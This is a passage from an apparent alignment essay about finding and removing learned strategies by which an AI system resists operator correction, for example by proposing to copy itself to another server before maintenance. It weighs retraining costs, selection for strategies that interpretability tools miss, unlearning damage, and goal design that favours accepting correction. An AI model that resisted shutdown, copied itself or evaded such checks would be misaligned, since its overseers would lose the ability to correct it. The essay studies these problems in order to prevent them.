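A commenter on Wentworth's essay proposed that, if interpretability tools can detect a search and its target, developers could instead restart training and guide it towards the target they want. The commenter noted that retraining a large model is expensive, but developers might not have to finish each run because the search and its target could settle early.

In *Interpretability Research for the Most Important Century*, Murphy (2022) explored the case for prioritizing interpretability in alignment research. In another comment on the essay, he doubted that tools able to detect a system's goal would automatically let engineers retarget it. He thought engineers might instead restart training whenever the tools found the wrong goal, which would be clunkier but could achieve much of the same benefit.

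Detecting a stored strategy early would greatly reduce the computing needed to remove it by retraining. If the strategy becomes visible after 10% of training, four abandoned attempts and one complete run use as much computing as 1.4 complete runs. If it can be detected only at the end, the same five attempts use as much as five complete runs. Developers already do some checking during training. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment problems before training had finished. However, a behavioural assessment does not reveal where in the network a preference is.

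Restarting training until the tools find nothing is risky, because it also selects for strategies that the tools miss. Suppose half of all training runs produce a stored strategy, and the tools miss one in ten of them but never raise a false alarm. The first run that looks clean then has a 9% chance of containing the strategy. If the training tasks lead 95% of runs to produce it, the chance is 66%. Besides restarting, developers therefore need to change whatever produced the strategy, for example by adding tasks that operators cancel and rewarding the system for stopping.

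This is the most expensive of the four remedies if developers need many complete training runs, but it is the only one that removes the cause before the strategy forms. Developers may misidentify the cause, but they could test their explanation cheaply by training small systems with and without the suspected tasks.

### What removal costs in competence

All four remedies could make the system less capable, because its knowledge of resources and threats is also part of what makes it useful. The commenter who raised the Stockfish objection argued that heuristics multiply a search's speed instead of adding to it. If three heuristics each make a search ten times faster, losing one makes it ten times slower, and losing all three makes it a thousand times slower. Another participant expected retargeted systems to face less competition, so inefficiency would matter less.

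After a stored strategy is deleted, the system has to work it out again whenever a task needs it, so the amount of extra computation depends largely on how many tasks need it. Operators rarely make corrections, so deleting a strategy for resisting them should add very little computation. Deleting a strategy for gathering resources could add a lot, because many tasks may need it.

In practice, the stored strategies and the search may share parameters, and the available results show that unlearning does some damage to abilities the model should keep. When Lee and colleagues used their damage-and-repair method to remove knowledge relevant to weapons from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by an average of 4.88%. They attributed this to too little training during the repair. In their arithmetic experiments, where the model was supposed to keep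 addition and subtraction, one unlearning method left it with 80% accuracy on those skills and another with 62%.

Engineers can limit the damage by removing only the tendency to counter a threat and leaving the system's knowledge of the threat in place.

| What training stored | What engineers should do with it |
|---|---|
| Maintenance will take the system offline tonight | Keep it, because the system has to plan around the maintenance and warn users |
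| A copy on another server would survive the maintenance | Keep it, because the engineers may ask for a backup |
| Save unfinished work before an interruption | Keep it |
| Restore access after losing it | Keep it for faults, but add an exception for access that operators have revoked |
| Before any interruption, propose copying the system to another server | Remove it |

Unlearning methods rely on examples to make these distinctions, so the choice of examples matters. One method Lee and colleagues used makes a model's outputs as uncertain as possible on the unwanted examples. If every example with a maintenance notice were in the unwanted set, the system might become uncertain about maintenance in general. Engineers could reduce this risk by including the same notice in both sets, paired with copying the system in the unwanted set and with saving work, stating when the maintenance starts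 and explaining what it will change in the other.

### When the new goal still rewards survival

Removing a stored strategy achieves little if the new goal gives the system a reason to protect itself, because the search can derive the strategy again. The system would still have the knowledge required to do this, since the engineers had good reasons to keep that knowledge.

Suppose the system has a 95% chance of finishing its report if it resists maintenance and a 60% chance if it accepts. Under the new goal, a finished report is worth 1 and accepting correction is worth an additional w. Resisting then scores 0.95 and accepting scores 0.60 + w, so accepting scores higher only if w is greater than 0.35. If a correction would prevent the report altogether, w has to be greater than 0.95. Deleting the tendency to propose copying doesn't change any of these numbers, and the search can still find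 that strategy without it.

A deletion might therefore seem to work in short tests, when the system has little time to plan, but fail when it has more time. Further training could also undo it. If the search keeps producing the plan to make a copy, and doing so keeps raising the training score, training could store the plan again for the same reason as before.

Engineers would do better to get the goal right before removing stored strategies. If the goal values accepting correction highly enough, a search with enough time to plan can reject a leftover tendency to resist, and further training can weaken that tendency. Without such a goal, the system would resist whenever its search correctly found that resisting served its goal, even if every stored strategy had been removed.
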